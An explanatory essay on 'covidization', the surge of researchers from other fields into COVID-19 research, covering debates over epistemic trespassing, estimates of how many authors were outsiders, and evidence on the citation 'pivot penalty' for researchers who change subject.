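# The quality of COVID-19 research by scientists from outside the field

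## What covidization means and how the quality of research can be judged

Covidization is the pull of researchers, money and attention toward COVID-19, whatever the researchers had studied before the pandemic. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor of medicine who studies how scientists do research, wrote in *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science* (2024) that about two million scientists had published on COVID-19 within four years, and judged that most of them had gone far beyond their expertise. The dispute is over whether outsiders' work was worse than specialists'. Outsiders are researchers whose earlier publications are in another field, while specialists had published on the relevant subject before the surge in COVID-19 research, though studies define the two groups differently.

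### Pai's warning and the opposite hope

Madhukar Pai, an epidemiologist who directs the tuberculosis center at McGill University, introduced the word "for the want of a better term" in *'Covidisation' of academic research*, an April 2020 post on a Springer Nature website. Pai wrote that every major university had called for rapid grant proposals on COVID-19 within weeks, and that some funders had cancelled their ordinary competitions while opening special ones. The money was attracting "researchers who have never done any infectious diseases work in their entire careers".

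Pai acknowledged that many scientists from outside the field wanted to help, but warned that people without training in an area could get the research completely wrong or crowd onto the same few ideas. Authors were already making all sorts of claims in preprints, papers released before peer review, and journalists were misreading them. Other subjects, including Pai's own, stood to lose both people and funding. About a year later, 19 science and medicine societies made a similar complaint in an open letter, which Research Professional News reported in *Medical research not related to the pandemic has taken a hit*. The societies also blamed distancing rules that hampered field work, so their letter doesn't show how much harm came from the diversion of money alone.

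One preprint fits the warning closely. The New York Institute of Technology announced it on 30 March 2020 under the title *TB Vaccine Could Be a Valuable Weapon in COVID-19 Fight*. New York Tech's *Staff & Faculty Directory* lists the lead researcher, Gonzalo Otazu, as a neuroscientist whose research includes how the brain identifies odors. Otazu's group compared countries by their policy on BCG, the century-old vaccine against tuberculosis. The policy data came from an atlas that Pai's team had built, as Pai (2020) remarked in *BCG against Coronavirus* about the whole flurry of such studies. Countries that had vaccinated every child for decades had fewer deaths. Japan, which began in 1947, had 0.28 deaths per million people, while Iran, which began in 1984, had 19.7. The university suggested that the vaccine could be a game-changer, and Forbes and Bloomberg picked up the story.

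Four doctoral students in epidemiology at McGill then criticized the preprint in *Universal BCG vaccination and protection against COVID-19*. Faust, Huddart and colleagues wrote that a comparison of whole countries can suggest a hypothesis but cannot show what a vaccine does in a person's body. Poorer countries were more likely to vaccinate everyone and less likely to test for the virus, so they would report few cases whether or not the vaccine worked. Their populations were also younger. The case counts dated from 21 March, and India's rose from 195 to 1,071 over the next ten days. Tuberculosis researchers also knew that BCG's protection against tuberculosis itself almost disappears by age 12, which made it hard to see how a shot in infancy could protect old people from a different disease.

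The idea was reasonable enough that infectious-disease specialists began recruiting for a trial in March 2020. In *A Randomized Trial of BCG to Reduce COVID-19 in Healthcare Workers (BRACE)*, Pittet, Messina and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 3,988 health workers in five countries to receive either BCG or a placebo. Within six months, an estimated 14.7% of the BCG group and 12.3% of the placebo group fell ill with COVID-19. The BCG group did worse, though chance could explain the difference. Specialists and outsiders had considered the same hypothesis, but the preprint was too confident in drawing a conclusion from data that could not support one.

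Others welcomed the rush of newcomers. *A High-Speed Scientific Hive Mind Emerged from the COVID Pandemic*, by the biologists Joseph Bak-Coleman and Carl Bergstrom (Scientific American, 2022), describes economists, physicists, engineers and psychologists who dropped everything to find out how they could contribute. On this view, the public funds millions of researchers and should call on them in an emergency. American scientists had changed course in large numbers before, turning to influenza in 1918, malaria during the Second World War and polio after it (Route Fifty, 2020). Newcomers might also bring methods that the specialists lacked.

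The successes that Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom list are weak evidence for the value of outsiders, because nearly all of the people responsible were working in or near their own fields. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome within days of identifying it, vaccine developers used the genome, and physicians who compared notes on their patients learned to give anticoagulants. These achievements are good evidence for the value of speed and open sharing.

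### What made entry easy

Publishing in a journal is usually slow. An editor sends the manuscript to other scientists, who criticize it, and the authors revise it, often after more experiments or analysis. Almost half of submissions are rejected, and their authors have to start again at another journal. In the life sciences, the process takes about six months, according to *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* (Fraser, Brierley and colleagues, 2021). An author who posts a preprint skips this process. The server's staff screen the manuscript, and then anyone can read it.

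Researchers had made little use of preprints in earlier epidemics. Fraser and colleagues counted 78 preprints on Zika and 10 on Ebola posted to bioRxiv, a large biology server, over the whole course of those outbreaks. In the first ten months of COVID-19, bioRxiv and its medical counterpart, medRxiv, received 10,232 preprints on the disease. Those on bioRxiv were shorter than other preprints, with a median of 3,965 words against 5,427. Among corresponding authors on the two servers, 85% of those writing about COVID-19 were posting their first preprint there, compared with 69% of those writing on other subjects. Fraser and colleagues also found that most authors with an earlier preprint had stayed fairly close to their old field, but that comparison leaves out the 85% who had no earlier preprint to compare.

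Journals also sped up, many by fast-tracking COVID-19 manuscripts. An analysis of 529 articles in 14 journals, cited in *Monitoring Information Flow on Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, found that average turnaround fell from 117 days to 60. *Publication Patterns' Changes due to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aviv-Reuven and Rosenfeld, 2021) found that the quicker acceptance of COVID-19 papers was partly at the expense of papers on other subjects. Faster review is not necessarily worse, since a manuscript can wait weeks before a reviewer reads it. But reviewers were scarce, and *No time for that now!*, a study of peer review during the pandemic, opens by questioning whether COVID-19 papers had to meet the same standards as other papers.

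Researchers' own circumstances also played a part. Laboratories shut and clinical trials stalled, as *Competing with a pandemic* recounts. A scientist whose laboratory had closed could still write a COVID-19 paper from home with a computer and the public case counts. Institutions advised people who could not continue their normal work to "adapt" it to the pandemic, according to Research Professional News' *Fears researchers 'who don't really know anything about it' being pressured*. The social psychologist Petra Boynton told the outlet that academics who knew little about the disease were under pressure to pursue COVID-19 funding. Boynton thought this was more common in psychology, the social sciences and the periphery of medicine, but was relaying what others had said and had no figures.

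### Epistemic trespassing

Philosophers already had the term "epistemic trespassing" for what worried Pai. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) had applied it two years earlier to experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. The standard example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

Ballantyne describes an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. A trespasser may lack either or both. A physicist who can fit an epidemic curve but does not know how hospitals record deaths has some of the skill without the evidence. Many questions also need evidence or skills from several fields, and Ballantyne calls these "hybridized". The pandemic raised many such questions. Whether to close schools, for example,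 is a question about infection, children's learning and parents' work, so an epidemiologist who answers it alone is also trespassing.

Ballantyne argues that people who notice they are trespassing should lower their confidence unless they have a good defence. Dismissing the other field as irrelevant usually takes some knowledge of it, and continued disagreement among experts casts doubt on any claim that the trespasser's own evidence settles the matter. The defence Ballantyne expects to hear most often is that skills carry over, which is also the relevant one for mathematicians and computer scientists who began studying epidemics. Skills do sometimes carry over. In a 1908 experiment, which other researchers repeated in 1941, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit an underwater target after the experimenters changed its depth. The same principle applied to both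 tasks. Skills are harder to transfer between distant fields, and people who fail often believe they have succeeded. Even newcomers whose skills transfer perfectly still lack the new field's evidence.

Ballantyne distinguishes holding a confident opinion about another field's question from investigating it, and allows that investigation can be perfectly proper. Outsiders who published on COVID-19 were therefore not necessarily trespassing.

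In 2020 Ballantyne and the psychologist David Dunning applied the idea to the pandemic in Scientific American's *Which Experts Should You Listen to during the Pandemic?* One of their examples was an American legal scholar whose model indicated in mid-March that "about 500" Americans would die. The country passed that number by the end of the month. Such mistakes can also hurt specialists. Upworthy Science's *Who Qualifies as an "Expert"* says that early forecasts of a quick end to the epidemic led people to distrust epidemiological models in general. Ballantyne and Dunning concede that outsiders are sometimes right, as the meteorologist Alfred Wegener was about continental drift, and they advise newcomers to work with people trained in the field.

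In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley concede something to each side. They argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than philosophers have recognized. That seems right for the pandemic, when so much of the data and so many papers were free to read. But they think trespassers almost always lack the know-how, which comes from long experience in a field, to judge whom to take seriously and when to be careful about dissent. The BCG preprint fits this description better than it fits Ballantyne's. Otazu's group could run the statistics and had the best available atlas of vaccine policy, but they gave too little weight to how seldom epidemiologists trust a comparison between countries. If Levy and Varley are right, outsiders' papers should go wrong more often by neglecting things that specialists take for granted than by getting the mathematics wrong.

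### Measures of quality

Finding out whether outsiders did worse requires measuring the quality of their papers, and every available measure has a major flaw.

Citations, the number of times later papers refer to a given one, are the easiest measure to count. They reflect attention, which followed the topic during the pandemic. Ioannidis reports that 98 of the 100 most-cited papers in all of science in 2020 and 2021 were on COVID-19. An ecologist who switched to the virus could expect more citations for work of the same quality, so a raw comparison with the ecologist's earlier papers would overstate the quality of the new work. Scientists also keep citing studies that others have clearly refuted. Another measure is the standing of the journal that accepts a paper, which has the advantage that an editor and a few reviewers have read the paper. But they judge it before anyone has tried to use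 the result, and in 2020 they had many more submissions to judge. By September the New England Journal of Medicine had received 30,000, which was 16,000 more than in all of 2019, according to Route Fifty.

Reviewers can judge clinical studies more directly, using a standard checklist. They check, for example, whether the investigators assigned patients to treatments at random and whether the people who assessed the outcome knew who had received what. They then rate the risk of bias, which is how likely the design is to give a wrong answer. The rating is about the design, and a badly designed study can still reach the right answer. The rating also depends on what the investigators chose to report. John Carlisle, an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, demanded the raw data behind many of the trials submitted there. According to Ioannidis, he concluded that the results of 30 to 40% of those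 trials were either hopelessly muddled or clearly fraudulent. Reviewers who fill in a checklist from the published text may well miss such a trial.

Retraction is the formal withdrawal of a published paper, for reasons such as error or misconduct. It happens only when somebody notices a problem, complains, and persuades a journal to act. Ioannidis estimates that half a million such trials would be in circulation if Carlisle's figure held across medicine, so the absence of a retraction is only weak evidence that a paper is sound. Retraction is also a poor measure of competence, because the retracted paper may be a fraud by someone who knew the field very well.

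The accuracy of a prediction is the measure of quality that is hardest to dispute. Readers can see that "about 500" was wrong without a reviewer's opinion. But most papers contain no prediction. One accurate forecast may also be luck, so a fair test needs many forecasts from the same people. Forecasts can also change what happens, because people who hear that a wave is coming may stay at home. Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom give such changes in behavior as one reason modelers struggled to predict the size and timing of waves. Even the outcome can be uncertain, since the number of recorded cases depends on how many tests a country runs.

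### Separating expertise from haste

Ioannidis, citing audits of clinical papers, says most of the peer-reviewed COVID-19 literature is low in quality. He gives two reasons to expect this: authors lacked basic skills in the areas they had entered, and they rushed too much of the work. Both may be true, but the audits alone don't show how much each contributed.

COVID-19 papers differed from other papers in several ways at once. More of their authors were new to the subject, authors wrote faster, reviewers had less time, and the early data were poor for everybody. The papers received less scrutiny before publication but far more afterwards because so many people read them. Having more readers to find mistakes could by itself raise the number of retractions, even if authors made errors at the usual rate.

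Comparing COVID-19 papers with papers on other diseases is not enough to show whether outsiders did worse work than specialists. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that reviewers find serious flaws in 40% of COVID-19 papers and 20% of papers on other diseases. If 40% of the specialists' COVID-19 papers also have serious flaws, the outsiders did no worse, and the extra flaws came from the emergency. If the specialists' figure is 20%, the outsiders' papers account for the increase.

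Comparing outsiders with specialists who worked on the same question at the same time would distinguish the two cases. Both groups would then have the same case counts and deadlines, and would be equally likely to face hostile readers. Otazu's preprint and the trial by Pittet and colleagues don't allow this comparison, because the preprint was a quick analysis of public data in March 2020, while the trial took about three years and thousands of volunteers. A proper match for the preprint would be an analysis of the same atlas by tuberculosis specialists in the same month.

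Even a well-matched comparison has problems. Outsiders choose which questions to study, and presumably prefer those that suit their tools. Many papers come from mixed teams, which Ballantyne and Dunning recommend, and these teams belong to neither group. Haste and inexperience may also be connected, because a newcomer who does not know a field's common mistakes will often finish sooner than a specialist who stops to check for them. Comparing only papers written at the same speed would then remove part of the effect that the comparison is meant to find.

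## How many COVID-19 authors came from outside the field

Estimates of the share of COVID-19 authors who were outsiders range from about a quarter to more than nine in ten. The people who made these estimates agree that the influx was enormous, but differ on whether "outsider" means someone from outside the study of epidemics, someone from outside the study of coronaviruses, or anyone writing outside their own usual subjects.

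### Authors who left their usual subfields

*The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* (Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel et al., 2021) counted 210,863 items on COVID-19 by 720,801 authors in Scopus, a large commercial database of scholarly publications, as of 1 August 2021. Those authors were about 7% of everyone who had published anything since the start of 2020. Only 54% of the items were ordinary articles. Many of the rest were letters, notes and editorials, so some of the people counted as authors had only signed a letter.

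To identify each person's main field, the team kept the 360,005 authors with at least five full papers in their careers and assigned each to the subfield in which they had published most. All 174 subfields of science included someone who had written about COVID-19. Physics and astronomy had the lowest rate of any broad field, but 5,364 of its researchers, or 1.7% of those active, still wrote about COVID-19.

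The team counted authors as outsiders if their COVID-19 work was mainly in a subfield outside their own top three. About 100,000 of the established authors, or 28%, were outsiders by this measure. One of them was an expert on solar cells who wrote about the epidemiology of COVID-19 among health workers. Specialists in fisheries, birds, insects and architecture had also published on the disease.

This measure can both undercount and overcount authors from outside the field. The classification sorts papers largely by journal, so a physicist who fits a curve to the death counts and publishes it in a physics journal does not count as having left physics. The 28% therefore leaves out the sort of author Pai was worried about. It can also include a lung specialist who has only ever written for lung journals but publishes a report on COVID-19 patients in a public health journal. Ioannidis and colleagues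 acknowledge that nobody can sort papers into fields precisely, but they don't estimate how far either error shifts the figure.

Researchers from distant fields can also write about COVID-19 without overstepping their expertise. Ioannidis and colleagues note that experts on music or second-language learning may have something relevant to contribute, and that almost anyone can reasonably write about how the pandemic affected their own work. They were troubled by researchers from unrelated fields answering medical questions, and had noticed many such papers but did not count them. They also note that someone may have training in a subject they never published on, which a publication record would not show. This could be true even of the solar-cell expert.

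Most of the established authors (224,033, or 62%) worked in clinical medicine or public health, which makes the influx look less unusual. Researchers in emergency and critical care medicine were the most likely to have published on COVID-19 (37%), followed by anaesthesiologists (34%), virologists (32%) and epidemiologists (31%). But Scopus classed only 3,830 researchers as epidemiologists, so they made up 1,176 of the authors, compared with 9,825 from surgery. Many people trained in epidemiology are presumably classed under the disease they study. Still, even if all 3,830 had written about COVID-19, they would have made up only about 1% of the established authors, so a literature this large was bound to come mostly from researchers in other fields.

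### Comparison with earlier epidemics

Ioannidis and colleagues ran similar searches for five other infectious diseases, again counting only authors with at least five full papers. The table gives the busiest year they found for each of those diseases and the first year of COVID-19.

| Disease | Year | Authors who published on it that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 | 2020 | 245,222 |
| HIV/AIDS | 2016 | 54,409 |
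| Tuberculosis | 2016 | 28,274 |
| H1N1 influenza | 2011 | 13,983 |
| Zika | 2017 | 10,182 |
| Ebola | 2016 | 6,855 |

The contrast is even larger for authors writing on a disease for the first time. HIV had killed more than 35 million people, yet it never attracted more than 17,968 new authors in one year. COVID-19 attracted nearly 14 times as many in 2020. But everyone was new to COVID-19 that year, including virologists who had spent fifteen years studying the closely related virus that causes SARS. These numbers therefore don't show how many of the new authors came from outside the field.

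The influx also continued after the emergency ended. *Massive covidization and subsequent decovidization of the scientific literature* (Ioannidis, Collins and colleagues, April 2025) extended the count to 1 August 2024 and found 718,660 items by 1,978,612 authors. The author total is slightly unreliable because 43% of those authors had fewer than five full papers, and some of them are duplicates that Scopus created by wrongly splitting one person's record. The count of 1,127,215 authors with at least five papers is more reliable.

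Papers on COVID-19 made up 4.7% of all scientific publications in September 2021, and their share stayed above 4% for another year. It then fell steadily to 1.9% in July 2024. Recorded deaths fell much faster, by more than 95% from their last peak in February 2022 to the summer of 2023.

It is harder to tell whether the outsiders left first. The preprint of the update, *Covidization and decovidization of the scientific literature and scientific workforce* (2024), tracks the 2% most-cited researchers in each subfield. By 2023, more than half of these researchers were publishing on COVID-19 in only four subfields: emergency and critical care medicine, virology, public health and geriatrics. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that this may be a sign of more relevant expertise. That seems optimistic, since only two subfields were above half in 2020, when many outsiders were starting to publish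 on COVID-19. The number of subfields where at least a tenth of these researchers published on COVID-19 also rose, from 93 in 2020 to 100 in 2023.

### Authors who had never written about outbreaks

Sikdar, Venturini and colleagues estimated a much higher share of outsiders in *What we should learn from pandemic publishing*, a 2024 comment in Nature Human Behaviour. They used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, to look up what 1,306,230 COVID-19 authors had published between 2015 and 2019. They counted anyone with at least one paper on outbreaks or the epidemiology of infectious disease as an outbreak specialist. Only 7.7% of the authors qualified. Another 52% had published only on other topics, and the remaining 40% were first-time authors, with no papers in those five years.

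Outsiders made up 92% of COVID-19 authors if first-time authors count as outsiders, and 52% if they don't. Sikdar and colleagues describe first-time authors as junior researchers still in training, but the only evidence is that they had not published before. The group includes hospital doctors who had never had a reason to write a paper, but also doctoral students in epidemiology whose first paper was about COVID-19, and it makes little sense to call those students outsiders. If first-time authors are left out altogether, 87% of the rest had previously written nothing on outbreaks.

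Outbreak specialists contributed to more of the literature than 7.7% suggests. Of the 454,242 papers, 38.7% had at least one specialist author. Specialists' share of authors in any single month was higher, between 12% and 25%, because they published in more months than other people did. Their involvement fell over time, from 51% of papers in the first six months to just over a third from January 2021. In December 2022, 68% of papers had no specialist, and in another 28% specialists made up half the team or less. An author list also doesn't show whether a lone specialist designed the study or only commented on a draft.

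Some turnover is normal in any growing field. In *The COVID-19 Research Outbreak*, a 2023 conference talk, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues applied a similar test to two other subjects. People with earlier papers on the subject made up 30 to 40% of authors in deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large neural networks, and more than half in quantum electrodynamics, an established part of physics. The figure for COVID-19 in that version of the analysis was about 10%. Sikdar and colleagues also found that outsiders and first-time authors contributed to a substantially smaller fraction of papers on the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009–2010 and the 2012 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, than of papers on COVID-19. This is a better comparison than the number of authors new to each disease, because it accounts for authors' earlier work.

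### Whether doctors and virologists count as outsiders

The slides for the 2023 talk list the topics that made someone a specialist: "outbreak", "infectious diseases", "pandemic", "epidemic" and COVID-19 itself. By this test, an intensive-care doctor who had spent those five years publishing on ventilators and lung failure, and never on an infection, would be an outsider, grouped with psychologists and business scholars. Yet a paper on how to treat severe COVID-19 needs that doctor's knowledge. Virologists are less likely to be misclassified, since a database may well file their work under infectious diseases, but a virologist who had written only about the structure of viral proteins could still be missed.

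So 7.7% underestimates the share of authors with relevant expertise, by an amount that depends on which specialties count as relevant. The 2021 Scopus count included 30,505 established authors from critical care, anaesthesiology, respiratory medicine and virology. Adding them all to the outbreak specialists would raise the share only to about 10%, though this is a crude sum across two databases and different periods. Including all of clinical medicine would raise it much further, because most of the established authors in Scopus came from there. But a surgeon is not obviously better prepared than a statistician to estimate how fast a virus spreads.

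One paper in five years is a low bar, and a dermatologist who had helped to describe a single measles outbreak in that time would count as a specialist. Sikdar and colleagues also fixed everyone's status at the end of 2019, so a researcher who wrote twenty COVID-19 papers in 2020 and 2021 was still an outsider in 2022. Many newcomers committed to the subject. By August 2024, according to Ioannidis and colleagues, 584,397 authors owed more than half of their career citations to work on COVID-19. Part of the apparent decline in specialists after 2020 may be due to the definition, which did not allow newcomers to be reclassified as specialists.

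### Authors who had already studied coronaviruses

*COVID-19 as a Research Dynamic Transformer* (Ohniwa, Kijima and colleagues, 2021) gives the most extreme figure. It covers 39,804 coronavirus papers published in 2020 up to 17 August and listed in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Of these, 369 (0.9%) had an author among the 24,745 people who had published on coronaviruses from 2015 to 2019. In a comparable count for influenza, people who had published on it between 2014 and 2018 appeared on 24.6% of the papers from 2019.

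The matching method lowers both figures. Ohniwa and colleagues treated two author entries as the same person only if the name and the affiliation were both identical. They therefore counted a virologist who changed universities between 2018 and 2020 as two people. Presumably they also did this with a virologist who stayed at the same university but wrote the department's name differently.

Across 25 years of coronavirus papers, they found 252,292 combinations of name and affiliation, which occurred 273,759 times in all, or barely more than once each. If each combination were a different person, almost nobody would have written a second paper on coronaviruses. When they used names alone, 157,593 names occurred 337,946 times, or about twice each. But using names alone overcounts returning authors, because it merges different people who share a surname and initials. The true rate of return must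 lie between the rates given by the two methods, so 0.9% is too low.

The influenza count used the same method, so bad matching alone probably doesn't explain why its figure is 27 times higher. Most of the gap comes from the growth in coronavirus papers. PubMed had 831 coronavirus articles for all of 2019 and 42,647 for the first seven and a half months of 2020. If the earlier authors had written another 831 papers, they would have accounted for about 2% of the 2020 total. Influenza research had no such surge in 2019. The 0.9% is therefore poor evidence that coronavirus researchers stayed out of COVID-19 research, or that the people who joined them came from distant fields.

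Ohniwa and colleagues traced some groups of entrants to urology, digestive medicine, law and public policy, with no background in this type of virus. Many of the urologists were presumably writing about which operations to postpone, a question within their own specialty.

Having published on coronaviruses before the pandemic is an odd test of expertise in COVID-19. According to *One-Year In* (2022), coronavirus researchers before the pandemic came mainly from biomedical fields such as virology and infectious disease and from natural sciences such as chemistry. The test therefore counts an organic chemist who had worked on molecules against SARS as a COVID-19 specialist but excludes an epidemiologist who had spent a career on influenza.

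Vaccine research shows how misleading that can be. *The research foundation for COVID-19 vaccine development* (Messan, Sulima and colleagues, 2023) examined the 141 people who had each written at least ten papers on COVID-19 vaccines. It counted them as experts in a disease if they had published at least five papers on it from 2010 to 2019. Coronaviruses were only the fifth most common area of expertise, and influenza, cancer and HIV were all prominent. But eight of the ten most common areas were infectious diseases, and few people would think an HIV vaccine researcher unqualified to work on a coronavirus vaccine. The entrants also seem to have read the specialists' work, since 6,946 papers on COVID-19 vaccines cited coronavirus research about three times as often as research in any other area.

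### The scale of entry and the quality of the work

Most COVID-19 authors were outsiders if the field is defined as the study of outbreaks or of coronaviruses, but not by the measure that Ioannidis and colleagues used in 2021. By that measure, 72% of established authors stayed within their three usual subfields.

It is safer to say that the absolute number of outsiders was large. Even by the measure that gives the lowest count, about 100,000 established researchers left their usual subfields for COVID-19 within nineteen months, nearly twice the number of established researchers, specialists included, who published on HIV in its busiest year.

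None of these studies measured the quality of the outsiders' papers. Ioannidis and colleagues state that they did not assess quality. Sikdar and colleagues suggest that the shortage of specialists may point to a risk of bad practice, and mention the record number of retractions in 2023, but they did not check who had written the retracted papers. The counts don't show whether the 61% of papers with no outbreak specialist were worse than the rest.

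### Author expertise statements

Sikdar and colleagues want journals to require an "author expertise statement", in which each author lists their expertise in the paper's subject. It could extend the statement that many journals already print about who did what. They argue the idea has ample precedent, since American federal funding schemes require research teams to include experts on the subject. They are also building a free online platform where researchers can find collaborators in other fields, and they expect that a team whose statement shows an obvious gap would have a reason to use it.

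Such statements would improve counts like the ones above. An intensive-care doctor could mention years of treating lung failure, and a physicist could mention a degree in public health that no database records. It is less certain that the statements would improve the papers, and Sikdar and colleagues do not test the idea. Authors describing themselves might overrate how well their skills carry over, as Ballantyne warned. The statements might be more useful to editors, who could look for a reviewer from whichever field the team lacked. That would address Ioannidis and colleagues' concern that fundamentally flawed papers can pass peer review because the reviewers come from the same pool as the authors.

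## What moving to a new field costs in impact

When researchers move to a new subject, other scientists cite the resulting papers less, and the further the move, the fewer the citations. Hill, Yin and colleagues found this pattern, the "pivot penalty", in 25.8 million papers (*The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Nature, 2025). They also found a penalty of about the same size among COVID-19 papers, and their study is the broadest evidence on whether outsiders did worse. But they measured impact, which is only loosely related to whether a paper is right, and the cause of the penalty is still uncertain.

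### Measuring the size of a pivot

Hill and colleagues give each paper a pivot size between 0 and 1 instead of sorting researchers into outsiders and specialists. Pivot size depends on how much the journals a paper cites differ from those its author cited over the previous three years. Someone who keeps studying the same thing will mostly keep citing the same journals.

The calculation starts with two lists. One shows how often the author's recent papers cited each journal, and the other shows the same for the new paper. The cosine similarity of the lists is 1 if they contain the same journals in the same proportions and 0 if they have no journal in common. Pivot size is one minus this similarity:

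pivot size = 1 − (sum of the products of matching entries) ÷ (length of old list × length of new list)

The length of a list here means the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose an author's recent papers cited journal A six times, journal B eight times and journal C never, which gives the list (6, 8, 0). A new paper cites A eight times and B six times, which gives (8, 6, 0). The products of the matching entries add up to 48 + 48 + 0 = 96, and each list, treated as a vector, has length 10. The similarity is 96 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.96, so the pivot is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. If the new paper's list is (0, 3, 4) instead, the products add up to 24 and the new list has length 5. The similarity is 24 ÷ (10 × 5) = 0.48, so the pivot is 0.52. A paper that cited only journal C would have a pivot of 1.

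Three researchers who wrote about the coronavirus in 2020 illustrate the range of pivot values. One had studied MERS in camels and viruses in bats, and had a pivot of 0.18 for a paper on isolating the new virus in cells. Another had a pivot of 0.51 for moving from HIV and influenza vaccines to a COVID-19 vaccine candidate. The third had worked on the statistics of urban crime and had a pivot of 0.95 for a paper on the difficulty of forecasting the epidemic. But this researcher had also published on "viral processes on networks", which is close to the mathematics of epidemics, so a pivot near 1 doesn't prove that someone lacks useful skills.

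Even papers within their author's broad field have an average pivot of about 0.5, compared with about 0.7 for papers in a field new to the author. For papers with several authors, Hill and colleagues average the authors' pivots. They leave out papers with fewer than five references and researchers with fewer than five papers, so they say little about the first-time authors who made up 40% of Sikdar and colleagues' count.

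A database that merged people with the same name would produce false pivots, so Hill and colleagues checked ten authors with pivots above 0.95 against public records such as CVs. All ten high-pivot papers belonged to the right person, as did at least 96% of all 158 papers they checked.

### The penalty in ordinary research

The main measure of impact is the hit rate, the share of papers among the 5% most cited in their field and year. Among papers published from 1970 to 2015, the hit rate was 7.4% for the smallest pivots and 2.2% for the largest. Papers with the smallest pivots also received about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, while those with the largest received about 55% fewer.

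The relationship was negative in 93.5% of 153 fields, and the ten exceptions contained only 0.18% of all papers. Three of the larger exceptions were branches of computing, where the database treats each year's conference proceedings as a new journal. A computer scientist who submits to the same conference every year can therefore seem to be changing subject.

Counting only published papers also understates the penalty, because many papers with large pivots are never published. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints posted from 2015 to 2018. Nearly all the preprints with the smallest pivots appeared in a journal within five years, but the publication rate for those with the largest pivots was 35% lower. If a third of large-pivot papers go unpublished, a hit rate of 2.2% among the published ones falls to about 1.5% among all those written.

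Some of the gap comes from the kind of researcher who makes large pivots. People whose work attracts few citations may have more reason to try something else, and their papers might have done poorly in any field. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, the decline in impact with pivot size became about a third shallower for papers published in 2010, and 45% shallower in a sample of researchers with several papers in the same journal. More than half of the gap therefore remains when the same person makes a large pivot.

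### Frequent moves and long moves

Other studies of topic switching seem to contradict each other. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018), Zeng, Shen and colleagues studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. They grouped each physicist's papers into topics by shared references, then counted how often consecutive papers belonged to different topics. The physicists with the most citations per paper switched less than their colleagues throughout their careers. The most productive physicists switched less than their colleagues in their first 12 years and more afterwards.

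Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, found the same negative correlation in the society's journals between how often physicists switched areas and how often others cited their later work. The correlation almost disappeared when they compared physicists with similar records over their first ten years. Physicists whose earlier papers had done well were more likely to stay in their areas, so the correlation seems to have arisen mostly because success discouraged switching.

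Yang and colleagues then measured how far scientists moved separately from how often. After they adjusted for earlier success and other differences, physicists who moved often but never far received up to 19% more citations per later paper than those who moved rarely but far. The patterns were similar in chemistry and biomedicine. These results remove most of the apparent conflict with Hill and colleagues, who measure only distance. Moving often to nearby subjects doesn't seem to reduce impact and may increase it, while moving far reduces it.

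COVID-19 research involved both short and long moves between fields. An influenza researcher who turned to the coronavirus made a short move, the kind Yang and colleagues would expect to succeed, while the expert on urban crime made a long one.

### Researchers whose subject collapsed

Even comparing a researcher's own papers can mislead, because researchers choose when to move. They may try a new field because they have run out of good ideas in the old one, and that slump, rather than the move, could explain the weak papers that follow. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for researchers who moved for a reason outside their control.

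The study used 13,455 retracted papers. A retraction gives people who were building on the paper a reason to work on something else, even though they did nothing wrong. The study compared researchers who had cited one of these papers before its retraction, excluding the paper's own authors, with matched researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, those who had cited the paper at least once increased their average pivot by 0.025 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Those who had cited it more than once increased their average pivot by 0.037, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points.

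This is good evidence that involuntary moves also reduce impact, but the size of the effect is doubtful. If the whole fall in hit rate came from pivoting, a move from 0 to 1 on the scale would lower it by 16 to 19 percentage points, which is more than twice the slope in the ordinary data and more than most researchers' entire hit rate. The retraction probably harmed these researchers in other ways. For instance, some of their unpublished results may have relied on the retracted paper, or colleagues may have lost interest in the topic.

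A smaller test on psychologists has the same problem in an extreme form. In 2015 a large project tried to repeat 100 psychology studies and failed with 64 of them. Hill and colleagues followed 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited one of those 64. These researchers also moved further and had fewer hits afterwards, but the estimate implies that a full pivot would lower their hit rate by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise and supports only the direction of the effect.

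### The penalty among COVID-19 papers

Hill and colleagues analyzed 82,900 COVID-19 papers from 2020. The median pivot was 0.82, compared with 0.60 for other papers that year. *How Has Covid-19 Shaped Scientists—and the Future of Science?*, a Kellogg Insight article on an earlier version of the work, reports that 67% of COVID-19 authors had no relevant earlier research. But authors with very relevant earlier work also pivoted further than they normally did, which is unsurprising because everyone was citing papers on a new disease, some of them in journals they had not needed to read before. The high median therefore partly reflects specialists adjusting to a new virus.

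In 83% of fields, scientists who wrote about COVID-19 had better citation records than those who did not, and in 82% they had longer careers, so they were not weak researchers.

Papers from 2020 had not had time to collect many citations, so Hill and colleagues estimated their impact from the journals that published them. They scored each journal by the share of its papers from 2000 to 2019 that had become hits, then gave every paper from 2020 its journal's score. The surge in citations to COVID-19 work does not distort this expected hit rate, but the rate also stays the same if a paper turns out to be badly wrong.

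COVID-19 papers appeared in more highly cited journals than other papers with the same pivot size. Among COVID-19 papers, though, the expected hit rate fell by 61% from the smallest pivots to the largest, compared with 59% for other papers from 2020. The advantage in journal placement helps to explain why so many researchers switched to COVID-19 despite this drop, since they could recover some of the loss by writing about the subject that editors wanted.

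Outsiders' papers fell short of those by people closer to the subject by about as much in COVID-19 research as in the rest of science that year, with a difference of only two points. If working in a hurry had hurt outsiders much more than specialists, the gap should have been clearly wider for COVID-19 papers. This doesn't rule out a large effect of haste on everyone's papers, or on errors that editors missed.

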